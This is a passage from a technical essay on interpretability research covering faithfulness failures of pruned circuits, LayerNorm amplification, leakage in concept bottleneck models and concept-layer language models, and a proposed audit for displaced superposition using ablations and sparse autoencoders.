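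Some nodes also changed roles after pruning. In a circuit for sentences with two people, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", one node was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the full model. In a circuit for predicting question marks, one node separated questions from statements after pruning but not before. A researcher who labelled these nodes from their activations in the pruned model would describe the full model wrongly.

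Circuits pruned on the two-person task can also fail on new inputs. Drori pruned only on sentences in which the two people had different genders, so the right pronoun could be found either by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The full model apparently matched the first person's gender, because it still gave the right answer 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used the opposite of the second person's gender and failed almost completely on same-gender sentences.

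It is uncertain how far these results carry over to the OpenAI experiments, because Drori replaced removed activations with zero instead of their average. Zeros usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones, though with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. A commenter who had run similar experiments reported that averages gave smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues did use averages, but they acknowledge that their circuits also fall short on stricter tests. In early experiments, replacing supposedly irrelevant activations with values from random text degraded the circuits much more than replacing them with averages.

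### LayerNorm as an amplifier

Part of the problem comes from the final LayerNorm, whose output doesn't depend on the length of its input. Suppose 20 nodes each push the stream by 0.1 towards the right answer, and the stream vector has a length of 10. If normalisation rescales the vector to a length of 1, the total push falls from 2 to 0.2. Now suppose a circuit keeps only two of these nodes, which together push by 0.2. If removing everything else shrinks the vector to a length of 1, the push after normalisation is still 0.2, so the two nodes seem to have as much effect as all 20.

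Drori confirmed that the vector entering the final LayerNorm was smaller in the pruned model. To remove the effect, Drori ran the full model on each input, saved the numbers its LayerNorms divided by, and used the same numbers in the pruned model. In the example, the two nodes' push would then be only 0.02. With these numbers fixed, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

Freezing did not reliably make the circuits more faithful, however. The circuits for the two-person task did better on same-gender sentences in the model with 3,072 channels, but worse in the model with 1,024. Drori found this surprising and suggested that the pruning settings might have been lucky for one model and unlucky for the other, since all 100 runs on each model relied on a single search for settings. Preventing this form of amplification seems sensible, but it does not prevent the other ways of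 cheating.

Zhang found that the same effect can distort comparisons between models. Zhang's pruning method kept each LayerNorm from dividing by less than it would in the full model. Removing this restriction reduced the circuits' agreement with their models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell from 0.78 to 0.63 for the dense model's circuits, but only from 0.74 to about 0.70 for the circuits of models with 90% of their weights removed. Without the restriction, pruned models could therefore seem to have smaller circuits than dense models.

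Something similar could affect OpenAI's 16-fold result. RMSNorm amplifies short vectors just as LayerNorm does, and the final rescaling of output scores can also compensate for weak circuits. Mean ablation should reduce the problem, because the removed nodes still contribute their averages to the vector's length. It is hard to predict whether correcting for the rest would favour the sparse model or the dense one. Drori suggests repeating the comparison with a pruning method that produces faithful circuits. A commenter proposed finding such circuits by letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate.

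This differs from the concern about SoLU, where the *trained model* may depend on LayerNorm to restore weak features. Drori keeps the weights fixed, and the amplification appears only after pruning has removed most of the network. The amplification is a flaw in the extracted explanation and provides no evidence about where the trained model stores its features. Drori makes the same point about weight-sparse training in general, writing that the results "only show that the pruning algorithm is flawed".

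The flaw still weakens the case that sparse weights separate features, because small circuits are a large part of the evidence. It is less likely to affect the results for individual weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed one weight at a time from an otherwise complete model, which leaves little room for the search to combine nodes in new ways and barely changes the length of the stream vector. The failures on long lists also occur in the full model, so they don't depend on pruning.

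## Extra information in the scores of concept bottleneck models

Training determines what each unit in a sparse network represents, whereas the designers of a concept bottleneck model choose this in advance. The model first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "black wing" and "medium-sized", and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. Its training data must therefore include labels for the concepts as well as the right answers.

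A concept predictor $g$ turns the input $x$ into scores $\hat c = g(x)$, and a label predictor $f$ turns the scores into an answer, $\hat y = f(\hat c)$. Each score is between 0 and 1 and is usually read as the probability that its concept is present. A person can see which concepts led to an answer. If a score is wrong, they can set it to 0 or 1, and the model recomputes the answer.

Both benefits depend on the scores containing only information about the concepts they are named after. Leakage occurs when the scores carry information about the answer that the true concept labels don't contain.

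### Two species with the same concepts

Suppose two equally common bird species share every yes/no concept, including black wings. A predictor given only the yes/no labels can't separate them, so at best it is right half the time, with a cross-entropy loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. But if the score for "black wing" is 0.93 for the first species and 0.81 for the second, the label predictor can separate them with a threshold of 0.87. Both scores round to "yes", so a person checking the concepts would see nothing wrong.

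Now suppose that person confirms that the wing is black and sets the score to 1. This is above the threshold for both species, so the model always answers with the first one. The model's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though the person gave it correct information.

Designers often train both predictors jointly, minimising the label loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss, which favours this kind of code. Lowering the second species' score from 0.93 to 0.81 adds $\ln(0.93/0.81) \approx 0.14$ to the concept loss on half of the images, or 0.07 on average, while the label loss falls by 0.69. Leakage therefore lowers the total loss unless $\lambda$ is above about 10. A smaller gap, such as 0.93 and 0.92, would add about a thirteenth as much to the concept loss, provided the label predictor could still tell the two scores apart.

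### Leakage without an incentive

Training the concept predictor first, without showing it the answers, removes this incentive. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues found that the scores still leak information about the answer (*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, 2021). Their model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true concept labels were always "no" and contained no information about the answer. A label predictor trained on the scores was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

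This works because a score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so their scores differ slightly even when the model is very confident that none of them is a 4.

The concepts don't even have to mean anything. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues divided the space of possible images with random planes and defined each concept as being on one side of a plane. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, using only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

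| Random concepts | Accuracy from true labels | Accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that saw the pixels directly reached 99% accuracy. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model's concepts are relevant to its task. Accuracy can also depend on details of the design. In a third example, true labels gave 74.5%, whereas scores gave 95.9% or 89.5%, depending on the activation function at the concept predictor's output.

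The middle column shows that exact 0/1 labels can also reveal more than expected. Some researchers call this leakage too, but it doesn't fit the definition above because the information is in the labels themselves.

### Where a missing concept goes

One of these experiments comes close to a controlled test of displacement. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent random numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and trained small networks to tell whether at least two were positive. The natural concepts for this task are the signs of the three numbers, but some of the networks were trained without labels for the sign of $z$.

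The true signs of $x$ and $y$ determine the sign of $z$ when they agree, but when they differ, $z$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. A predictor that uses only these two labels therefore can't exceed 75% accuracy or an AUC of 0.875. (AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) The model with only these two concept units reached an AUC of 0.999. To find out how, the researchers measured how well each unit alone predicted the sign of $z$.

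| Units in the bottleneck | AUC for $z$ from the $x$ unit | AUC for $z$ from the $y$ unit |
|---|---|---|
| three, all labelled | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| two, both labelled | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| two labelled and one spare | 0.68 | 0.69 |

When $z$ had no unit of its own, more information about it appeared in the other two units. Adding a spare, unlabelled unit removed more than half of this increase. Mahinpei and colleagues rightly concluded that spare units don't prevent leakage, but the table suggests that they reduce it.

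The spare unit probably represented $z$ in most runs, although they also thought that its AUC for $z$, 0.4 ± 0.4, showed that it failed to align with $z$ consistently. An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because reversing the unit's sign turns one into the other, and training gives an unlabelled unit no preferred sign. If ±0.4 is the standard deviation across runs, the AUC in a typical run was around 0.1 or 0.9.

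The two-unit model has more mixing in its remaining units than the fully labelled model does, and it still performs well. Both must be true if superposition has been displaced. However, the networks are tiny, and the AUC of a single unit is only an indirect measure of how features overlap.

### Hard concepts, prediction in sequence and side channels

A simple remedy is to pass the label predictor only zeros and ones, called hard concepts, instead of soft scores. The predictor learns from the true labels. In the bird example, both species then produce the same list and the leak disappears. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were uninformative by design. Soft scores gave high accuracy, while hard concepts gave close to the 50% expected from guessing.

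Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), asked why hard concepts usually lead to worse predictions. One reason is that the model predicts each concept separately. If it gives "fur" and "scales" each a probability of 0.5 for the same animal, its hard predictions will include both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time. To fix this, they predict the concepts in sequence, each from the input and the concepts already predicted, so that predicting "fur" rules out "scales".

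They tested this on hospital records, where the model predicts a warning score from 22 concepts such as "severe fever", and on photographs of birds, where it predicts which of 200 species is shown from 112 concepts. In both cases, the full set of concepts is enough to determine the answer.

| Model | Hospital: right answer | Birds: right answer | Birds: all concepts right | Human corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
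| soft, predictors trained separately | 45.9% | 72.8% | 48.1% | help |
| soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 48.0% | 82.7% | 47.9% | hurt |
| soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 47.9% | 82.1% | 0.1% | hurt |
| hard | 46.6% | 79.5% | 68.0% | help |
| hard, in sequence | 48.5% | 81.7% | 81.4% | help most |

Models with hard concepts scored 1.4 percentage points lower than the best leaky model on the hospital task and 3.2 points lower on the bird task. When the hard concepts were predicted in sequence, the models scored 0.5 points higher than the best leaky model on the hospital task and 1.0 point lower on the bird task. The jointly trained soft models still made mistakes after a person had supplied every concept, because the corrections erased the information that the label predictor relied on.

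The 0.1% figure counts only images with all 112 concepts right, so it is less dramatic than it looks. If errors were independent, an average accuracy of 94% per concept would produce it. Leakage cannot explain the 20-point gap in concept accuracy on the bird data between the first row and the hard model. Both models learn concepts from the concept labels alone, and they were equally accurate on the hospital data. But on the bird data, Havasi and colleagues trained the hard model for 150 passes and the soft ones for 60. They also gave the hard models a more flexible label predictor, so some of the gain in answer accuracy may not come from the hard concepts.

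Predicting concepts in sequence also takes more computing. Each pass through the hospital data took about six times as long as with ordinary hard concepts. On the bird data, each pass took about 1.6 times as long, and the model needed more passes.

Hard concepts and a better order of prediction cannot supply information that is missing from an incomplete list of concepts. Havasi and colleagues therefore added a side channel, a set of unnamed 0/1 units that the label predictor also takes as input. They used 20 units for the hospital task and 100 for the birds. With only some of the concepts available, the side channel raised accuracy to that of the leaky joint model. A user can switch the side channel off. A small extra network then fills in the values that the unnamed units would typically have given the named concepts, and the model performs like one with no side channel.

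To measure how much the model needs the side channel, they defined a completeness score,

$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)},$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. $C$ is the share of the available information about the answer that the named concepts contain. A high score can be misleading. Suppose that 200 equally common species form 100 pairs with identical concepts. Then $C = \ln 100/\ln 200 \approx 0.87$, but the named concepts alone can't identify more than half of the birds correctly. A side channel with 13% of the information would double the accuracy.

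Human corrections remained effective with the side channel. On the hospital task they worked as well as in a model trained on every concept, and on the birds they were less effective only with one or two groups of concepts. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) nevertheless cites Havasi and colleagues for the claim that a side channel sacrifices both interpretability and the ability to correct concepts. The objection about interpretability is reasonable, since nobody knows what the unnamed units mean, but the claim about corrections doesn't match the experiments by Havasi and colleagues.

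### The case for letting some information through

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of eliminating it, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, a model designed not to leak was right 47.6% of the time. One with 500 additional unnamed units was right 73.3% of the time and recognised the named concepts almost as well.

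A model like this can easily learn to ignore its named concepts, and correcting them then has little effect. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second label loss, computed after replacing every predicted concept with its true value. The named units are always correct when this loss is computed, so the unnamed ones only need to supply the information the named ones lack. Weighting this loss heavily made corrections effective even with 500 unnamed units.

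To check that the model still used its concepts sensibly, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species with those of the non-leaky model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as in two non-leaky models trained from different random starts. This is good evidence that both models use the named concepts in a similar way. But it doesn't show how much of the answer comes from the unnamed units, because hundreds of small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The difference in accuracy is a better measure of that, and suggests that about a third of the model's correct answers depend on something other than the 22 concepts.

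I find the argument convincing for accuracy and corrections, but less so for inspection. A user who reads the 22 concepts gets a partial explanation in either model, but in the non-leaky one the concepts at least account for everything the model used.

### Scoring leakage

Recent work tries to measure leakage directly. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use

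$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about the answer $y$ that remains once the quantities after the bar are known. In the bird example, the true labels leave 0.69 nats of uncertainty and the scores remove all of it, so the leakage is 0.69 nats, or one bit. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses the same quantity.

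To estimate leakage, researchers train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the scores, then compare their losses. Makonnen and colleagues tested this method on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. The estimates usually moved in the right direction, but they varied with the type of classifier and were sometimes negative, although true leakage cannot be. A classifier too weak to decode the scores will also miss leakage that the model itself can use.

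*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two scores. The first measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. The second measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 on the first, and a model that represents each concept with a vector scored 0.098. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also warns that such vectors tend to amplify leakage.

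The lowest leakage score, 0.0017, was for an architecture that predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept scores look pure because they don't have to carry any other information. A leakage score is therefore only meaningful alongside a check that the answer depends on the concepts.

Another test is to shuffle the concept labels before training, so that they no longer mean anything. A model that relies on the concepts' meaning should then do no better than chance. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a hard model stayed at or near chance, while one that models dependencies between concepts reached 5% on a task with 100 classes, where chance is 1%. A "label-free" model, a type that doesn't need human concept labels, remained almost as accurate as before. With the proper labels restored, revealing all the true concepts to the label-free model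 sharply reduced its accuracy, as expected if it had been using the scores as a code.

### Language models with concept layers

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) applies the idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, placed a concept layer between the last transformer layer and the unembedding. As Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains, this layer splits the final vector $h$ into three parts:

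$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 named concepts. The term $\hat u$ is a similar sum for concepts that the model discovers by itself, which number about 100,000 according to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*. The residual $\varepsilon$ is what remains. Because the unembedding is linear, the score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from $\hat k$, $\hat u$ and $\varepsilon$.

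This split doesn't restrict anything on its own, because the residual is defined as $h - \hat k - \hat u$ and so the three parts always add up to the original vector. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* nevertheless describes the split as cutting the direct path from the hidden state to the output. The pressure to use concepts comes from training, which randomly drops the residual so that the model can't rely on it.

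Guide Labs reports that in models trained with more compute, more of the prediction comes from concepts and less from the residual. But a small residual wouldn't mean that people understand the rest, because three quarters of the concepts had no name in advance. The residual's share also depends on how it is calculated. If the residual contributes +1 to a token's score and the other two contributions are +6 and −5, the residual is half of the total but a twelfth of the sum of the absolute values.

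The named concepts can also leak information. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its contribution would still be calculated exactly, but its description would be incomplete. To discourage this, training replaces the predicted named part with one built from the true labels, always at the start and less often later. It also penalises covariance between the named and unnamed parts.

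Neither measure prevents all leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that scores still leaked information after a method called concept whitening had removed the correlations between them, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if $s$ is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, then $s$ and $s^2$ are uncorrelated, although $s$ determines $s^2$.

The labels are also coarse, because each one applies to a whole chunk of text (about 150 tokens for web pages) and only requires the concept to be active somewhere in it. The model's probability for the chunk is $1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$, where $k_t$ is the concept's activation at token $t$. Once the activation at one token reaches 0.99, the concept loss barely depends on the activations at the other tokens, so they could carry other information.

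The loss in performance seems moderate. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much training compute.

The concept layer of Guide Labs' model also contains superposition by design. The layer has about 320 million parameters, 4% of the model's total, and the named directions alone require 33,732 parameters for each dimension of $h$. So $h$ has at most about 9,500 dimensions, and many of the more than 130,000 concept directions must overlap. The transformer layers underneath are unconstrained, and Guide Labs doesn't claim that their neurons or attention heads are interpretable.

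### How leakage differs from superposition

In both cases, a unit's exact value can contain more information than its label suggests. Elhage and colleagues suspected that small activations in SoLU models also carry extra information. Hard concepts also resemble the test in which Gao and colleagues restricted each node of a circuit to two values, since both remove any information encoded in a signal's strength.

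But leakage is defined relative to human labels, whereas superposition depends on the features that the network represents. Suppose the "black wing" unit measures how dark the wing is. It then represents a single coherent feature, with no overlapping directions, and leaks only because the label is yes or no. If the researchers relabelled their photographs with measured darkness, the leakage would disappear without any change to the network.

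A network can also have superposition without leakage. Its early layers may mix thousands of features while its last step passes on only zeros and ones. Superposition and leakage occur together in the experiment with the missing sign of $z$, where two units had to carry information about three independent features.

Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation, his term for one condition for harmless leakage, can be seen as a formal version of monosemanticity. It requires the part of the representation that a correction changes to carry about as much information about the answer as the true concept does. Localisation is weaker than monosemanticity in one respect, because the same part could also respond to something unrelated that had no bearing on the answer.

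Most leakage is also left over rather than displaced. Without the concept loss, the units would form an ordinary hidden layer and could carry anything that helped with the answer, so the loss generally reduces the extra information without removing all of it. The missing-sign experiment is different because its control also had a bottleneck, with one more labelled unit, and removing that unit increased the mixing in the other two.

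## How to test a network for mixed features outside its constrained part

An audit for displaced superposition compares a constrained network with a loss-matched control trained on the same text. The auditor should make each measurement below on both networks, preferably with three or more random seeds each, because a single pair of networks may differ by chance. The steps are ordered roughly from least to most work, and the results of the early ones help the auditor choose which parts of the network to examine in the later ones.

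### List every place that can carry information

The audit starts by listing every part of the network that could carry a feature towards the output, and the limits on each. For the Sparse Transformer, the list would look like this.

| Place | Numbers available per token | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 8,192 per layer | eight can be nonzero |
| strengths of the active neurons | up to eight per layer | none |
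| queries, keys and values | 768 per layer, if heads have the usual size | none |
| residual stream | 256 | none |
| normalisation scales | one per normaliser | none |
| token embeddings | 256 | none |

A normaliser divides the vector at each token by a number called the normalisation scale. This scale is easy to overlook, but it depends on every coordinate and affects everything that uses the result. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, studied three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium. These neurons have large output weights but move all next-token scores by about the same amount, which by itself leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. They seem to make the prediction less certain by lengthening the stream vector, so that the final LayerNorm shrinks everything else in it. Replacing the neurons' activations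 with averages raised the original model's loss but had no effect in a version without LayerNorm.

Biases set the thresholds at which neurons fire, so a network with constrained weights but unconstrained biases can still change what counts as a weak activation. Biases are constants, though, so they can't carry information about a particular input. Embeddings carry features of the current token before any constrained layer runs.

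A positive result at this stage means that the network has an unconstrained place with a path to the output. Nearly every design has several, so this is only a reason to measure them. An auditor who considers the listed places separately can also be misled. In the one-layer model that Chen and Olah studied, the right continuation could be identified only from the neuron and the residual stream together.

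### Sample the whole range of activations

For each unit in the sample, the auditor divides the range from zero to the unit's maximum into bands, perhaps ten, and draws the same number of examples from each, plus some on which the unit is inactive. Random sampling would produce almost only weak activations, and taking the strongest examples would leave those out. Raters then judge whether each example fits the unit's description, without knowing which network or band it came from. If a normaliser follows the units, the procedure should cover the values both before and after it.

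Each band needs a fair number of examples. If a rater finds no unrelated examples among 20, the 95% upper limit on their true share is still 14%. If the rater finds none among 50, the limit falls to 6%.

The warning sign is a unit that is clean when it fires strongly and mixed when it fires weakly, with a bigger difference between the two than in the control. Elhage and colleagues saw part of this pattern in their left/right neuron, although they had no control and the rater was not blinded.

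Unrelated weak examples might be noise. To check, a rater can write a second description from half of them and test it on the other half, where it should fail if the examples are noise. Even a description that passes only shows what makes the unit fire, and *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* treats coherent inputs as inconclusive evidence about the unit's role in the computation. The next step is to test whether the network uses the weak activations.

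### Remove the weak activations

The auditor sets every activation below some fraction of its neuron's maximum to zero, records the loss, and repeats this with higher fractions. The auditor should remove these activations all at once because small activations can add up. In a layer where 2,000 neurons each have an activation of 0.02, removing any one would hardly matter, but together they form a vector of length 0.89, more than a fifth as long as a single activation of 4.

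If the constrained network stores features in weak activations, its loss should rise sooner than the control's as the cutoff for removing activations increases. In an invented example, removing all activations below 10% of the maximum might raise its loss by 0.10 nats and the control's by 0.02.

This comparison can make the constrained network look better or worse than it is. A control with GELU has small negative activations on most tokens and may depend on them for reasons unrelated to superposition, which would make the constrained network look better. The control's activation function should therefore be as similar as possible to the constrained network's. The constrained network may look worse if its weak activations accurately signal the neuron's main feature. To check for this, the auditor can repeat the test and remove only the weak activations on tokens that don't fit the neuron's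 description.

Weak activations could also matter without encoding mixed features, by acting as a constant bias. Replacing them with their average, instead of zero, tests for this. If only zeroing does damage, they were acting as a bias and carried no information about the input.

Removing activations also shortens the vector, so any later normaliser will enlarge what remains. The auditor should run the test twice, once normally and once with scales saved from the intact network, as Drori did when pruning weight-sparse models. Saved scales prevent the ablation from creating new amplification, but they don't show whether the network depends on the amplification it already has.

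### Take the normaliser away

Answering that question requires replacing the scale with a constant. Baroni and colleagues did this for every LayerNorm in the four GPT-2 models, using

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\bar\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the usual learned gain and offset, and $\bar\sigma$ is the average standard deviation over a batch of tokens, frozen at the moment of replacement. Replacing all of the LayerNorms at once broke the model irreparably. They therefore replaced one at a time and fine-tuned in between, starting with those before the MLPs, then those before the attention heads, and finally the one before the unembedding. The whole process took 300 to 800 training steps.

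They also fine-tuned copies of the models for just as long with LayerNorm left in place. The table shows the loss on held-out web text.

| GPT-2 model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

Removing LayerNorm raises loss by 0.014 to 0.067 nats relative to copies fine-tuned with LayerNorm kept, and longer fine-tuning did not close this gap. Every model without LayerNorm still does better than its original, but that improvement comes from the fine-tuning. An audit that compared the models only with the originals would therefore have missed the harm from removing LayerNorm.

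For SoLU, the auditor would replace only the extra LayerNorm, as suggested earlier, and do the same in a control model with an equivalent LayerNorm. A much larger drop in performance in the SoLU model, mainly on tokens with short activation vectors, would be a sign of mixed features.

Fine-tuning also changes the network in other ways, which complicates the result. In GPT-2 Medium, the stream vector at the first token normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but without LayerNorm it stayed between about 300 and 500. The models also became overconfident. On one broad collection of text, GPT-2 XL had a mean loss of 130 without LayerNorm, compared with 2.4 for the original, although the medians were 1.09 and 1.01. A few sequences caused nearly all of the difference, so an auditor should look at the whole distribution of losses.

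Baroni and colleagues stabilised training by penalising differences in vector length between tokens, but only at the input of the final LayerNorm. An auditor of SoLU should not apply the same penalty at the suspect LayerNorm, because it would train the network to stop using short vectors and so remove the evidence the auditor is looking for.

One way to avoid removing LayerNorm is to train without it from the start. Baroni and colleagues expect this to work only for small language models, but most networks designed to be monosemantic are small. The other way is to replace LayerNorm with Dynamic Tanh, which applies $\tanh(\alpha x)$ to each coordinate. This is a poor choice for an audit because it also boosts weak signals relative to strong ones. With $\alpha = 1$, inputs of 4 and 0.1 differ by a factor of 40 before the tanh and 10 after it.

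Removing LayerNorm also makes the rest of the audit more accurate. Researchers often estimate a component's direct effect on the output by treating the final LayerNorm's scale as fixed. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, the average error of this estimate was 49% of the average effect, and it fell to zero once LayerNorm was removed. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping activations, did not become more accurate, so other nonlinearities must cause most of its errors.

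### Compare feature counts with the control

The steps so far don't distinguish displaced superposition from leftover superposition in the residual stream or attention heads. To do that, the auditor fits an SAE at every place on the list, in both networks, and compares how many features each SAE needs to reach the same reconstruction error. A transcoder is a better choice for a component with an input and an output. In the Sparse Transformer, Korznikov and colleagues found that transcoders recovered the true directions better than SAEs did. But a transcoder imitates a component, and the residual stream isn't one, so the auditor has to use an SAE there, even though displacement is perhaps most likely in the residual stream.

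The following numbers are invented. Suppose both networks have a loss of 1.50 and a 256-dimensional residual stream.

| Features needed | Control | Constrained, case A | Constrained, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| constrained MLP layer | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| residual stream | 6,000 | 11,000 | 6,000 |

Case A looks like displacement because the constrained layer has lost features, performance hasn't suffered, and the stream represents 5,000 more features in the same 256 dimensions. In case B, the stream still holds far more features than it has dimensions, but no more than in the control, so this is leftover superposition.

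Case A needs one more check, because the 5,000 extra features in the stream may not be among the 6,000 missing from the MLP. The auditor can run both networks on the same text and test whether each extra stream feature fires on the same tokens as a feature of the control's MLP layer. If most do, the evidence for displacement is strong; otherwise, the constrained network may represent different things.

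The network in Case B may work without the 6,000 missing features, or the SAE may have counted too many features in the control. The missing features may also be somewhere the auditor didn't measure, such as the attention heads. The totals need not match anyway, since one feature can appear in several places and the network can merge others.

A layer's width also affects its number of features per neuron. If the control has 1,024 neurons in this layer and the constrained network has 8,192, the ratio falls from 7.8 to 0.24. It would have fallen below one even if the constrained layer had kept all 8,000 features, so part of the improvement comes from the extra neurons.

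### Published measures of superposition

If the feature directions are known, there are direct measures of overlap. The capacity of Scherlis and colleagues, described earlier, is one. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a similar quantity,

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. It is 1 for each of several perpendicular features of length one and 1/2 for each member of an opposed pair. The paper also warns of a blind spot. If two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third has the negligible direction $(10^{-6}, 10^{-6})$, the third also scores 1, although the network has practically dropped it. The paper's remedy is to check the length of each direction separately. The blind spot comes from this version of the formula, because the numerator contains the length squared and the denominator contains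 products of two directions, also squared. The capacity formula squares the numerator as well and gives the dropped feature a score of about $2 \times 10^{-12}$.

In a real network, the directions are unknown. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, therefore start from the activations of an SAE. They calculate each SAE feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation over many inputs, and then

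$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons. $H$ is the Shannon entropy, which is highest when all the shares are equal. $F$ is the "effective" number of features, and $\psi$ above 1 indicates superposition. Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one of them has 70% of the activation and the others 10% each, $F$ falls to about 2.6.

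In 100 toy models that compress 20 features into five neurons, the SAE-based measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated directly from the models' weights. The measure also doesn't indicate superposition everywhere, which is reassuring. On sorting and reversing sequences, tasks whose features are not sparse, $\psi$ never went above 1, and the networks failed when compressed further.

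In Pythia-70M, an ordinary language model, it gave the highest counts for MLPs, followed by the residual stream and then attention. The same order in a constrained network would therefore not be unusual.

The main weakness of $F$ for detecting displacement is that it gives little weight to rare features, which are probably the first to be pushed out of a constrained layer because they contribute least to the loss. Suppose a layer uses 1,000 features equally, and a constraint elsewhere pushes 1,000 more into it that together account for 1% of the activation. The number of features has doubled, but $F$ rises only from 1,000 to about 1,058. Bereska and colleagues describe $F$ as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, but this layer would need 2,000, because 2,000 perpendicular directions take 2,000 dimensions however seldom the network uses half of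 them. An auditor should report the plain count of active features alongside $F$.

### Why SAE counts are weak evidence alone

The count depends on the size of the SAE, because an SAE with more columns may split one feature into several narrower ones. Bereska and colleagues tested this on a network with 64 hidden neurons. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, the count levelled off as they enlarged the SAE, but with a penalty of 0.01 it kept growing at every size they tried. They recommend using the measure only to compare networks analysed with identical settings. Even then, the auditor should repeat the comparison at several SAE sizes. Case A's gap of 5,000 features would probably be an artefact if it shrank to a few hundred with a larger SAE.

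The same sparse autoencoder (SAE) settings may not suit both the constrained network and the control. The constraint changes the statistics of the activations, so a sparsity penalty that suits the control might split or suppress features in the constrained network. Matching the reconstruction error helps, but an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were present at a time, and some were much more common than others. They gave each SAE the correct number of columns and sparsity. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were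 among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but another type, BatchTopK, recovered only three of the 3,200. The choice of SAE could therefore determine the outcome of an audit, and most types are worst at finding the rare features that matter here.

Readable features don't solve the problem. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well in tests of editing the model's behaviour.

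The language model itself can be random too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on their residual streams. In many settings, the features' interpretability scores were about as good as those from the trained models. When they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, scores fell almost to chance. A likely explanation is that text already consists of many sparse features, and a random network largely preserves this structure.

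An SAE can thus find thousands of readable features in a stream that training did not organise. However, Heap and colleagues found that features in the random models usually fired on one or a few particular tokens at every depth, whereas those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. An auditor could therefore give more weight to extra stream features that depend on context. The scores also separated random from trained models better at the smallest sizes, which is encouraging for audits of small networks.

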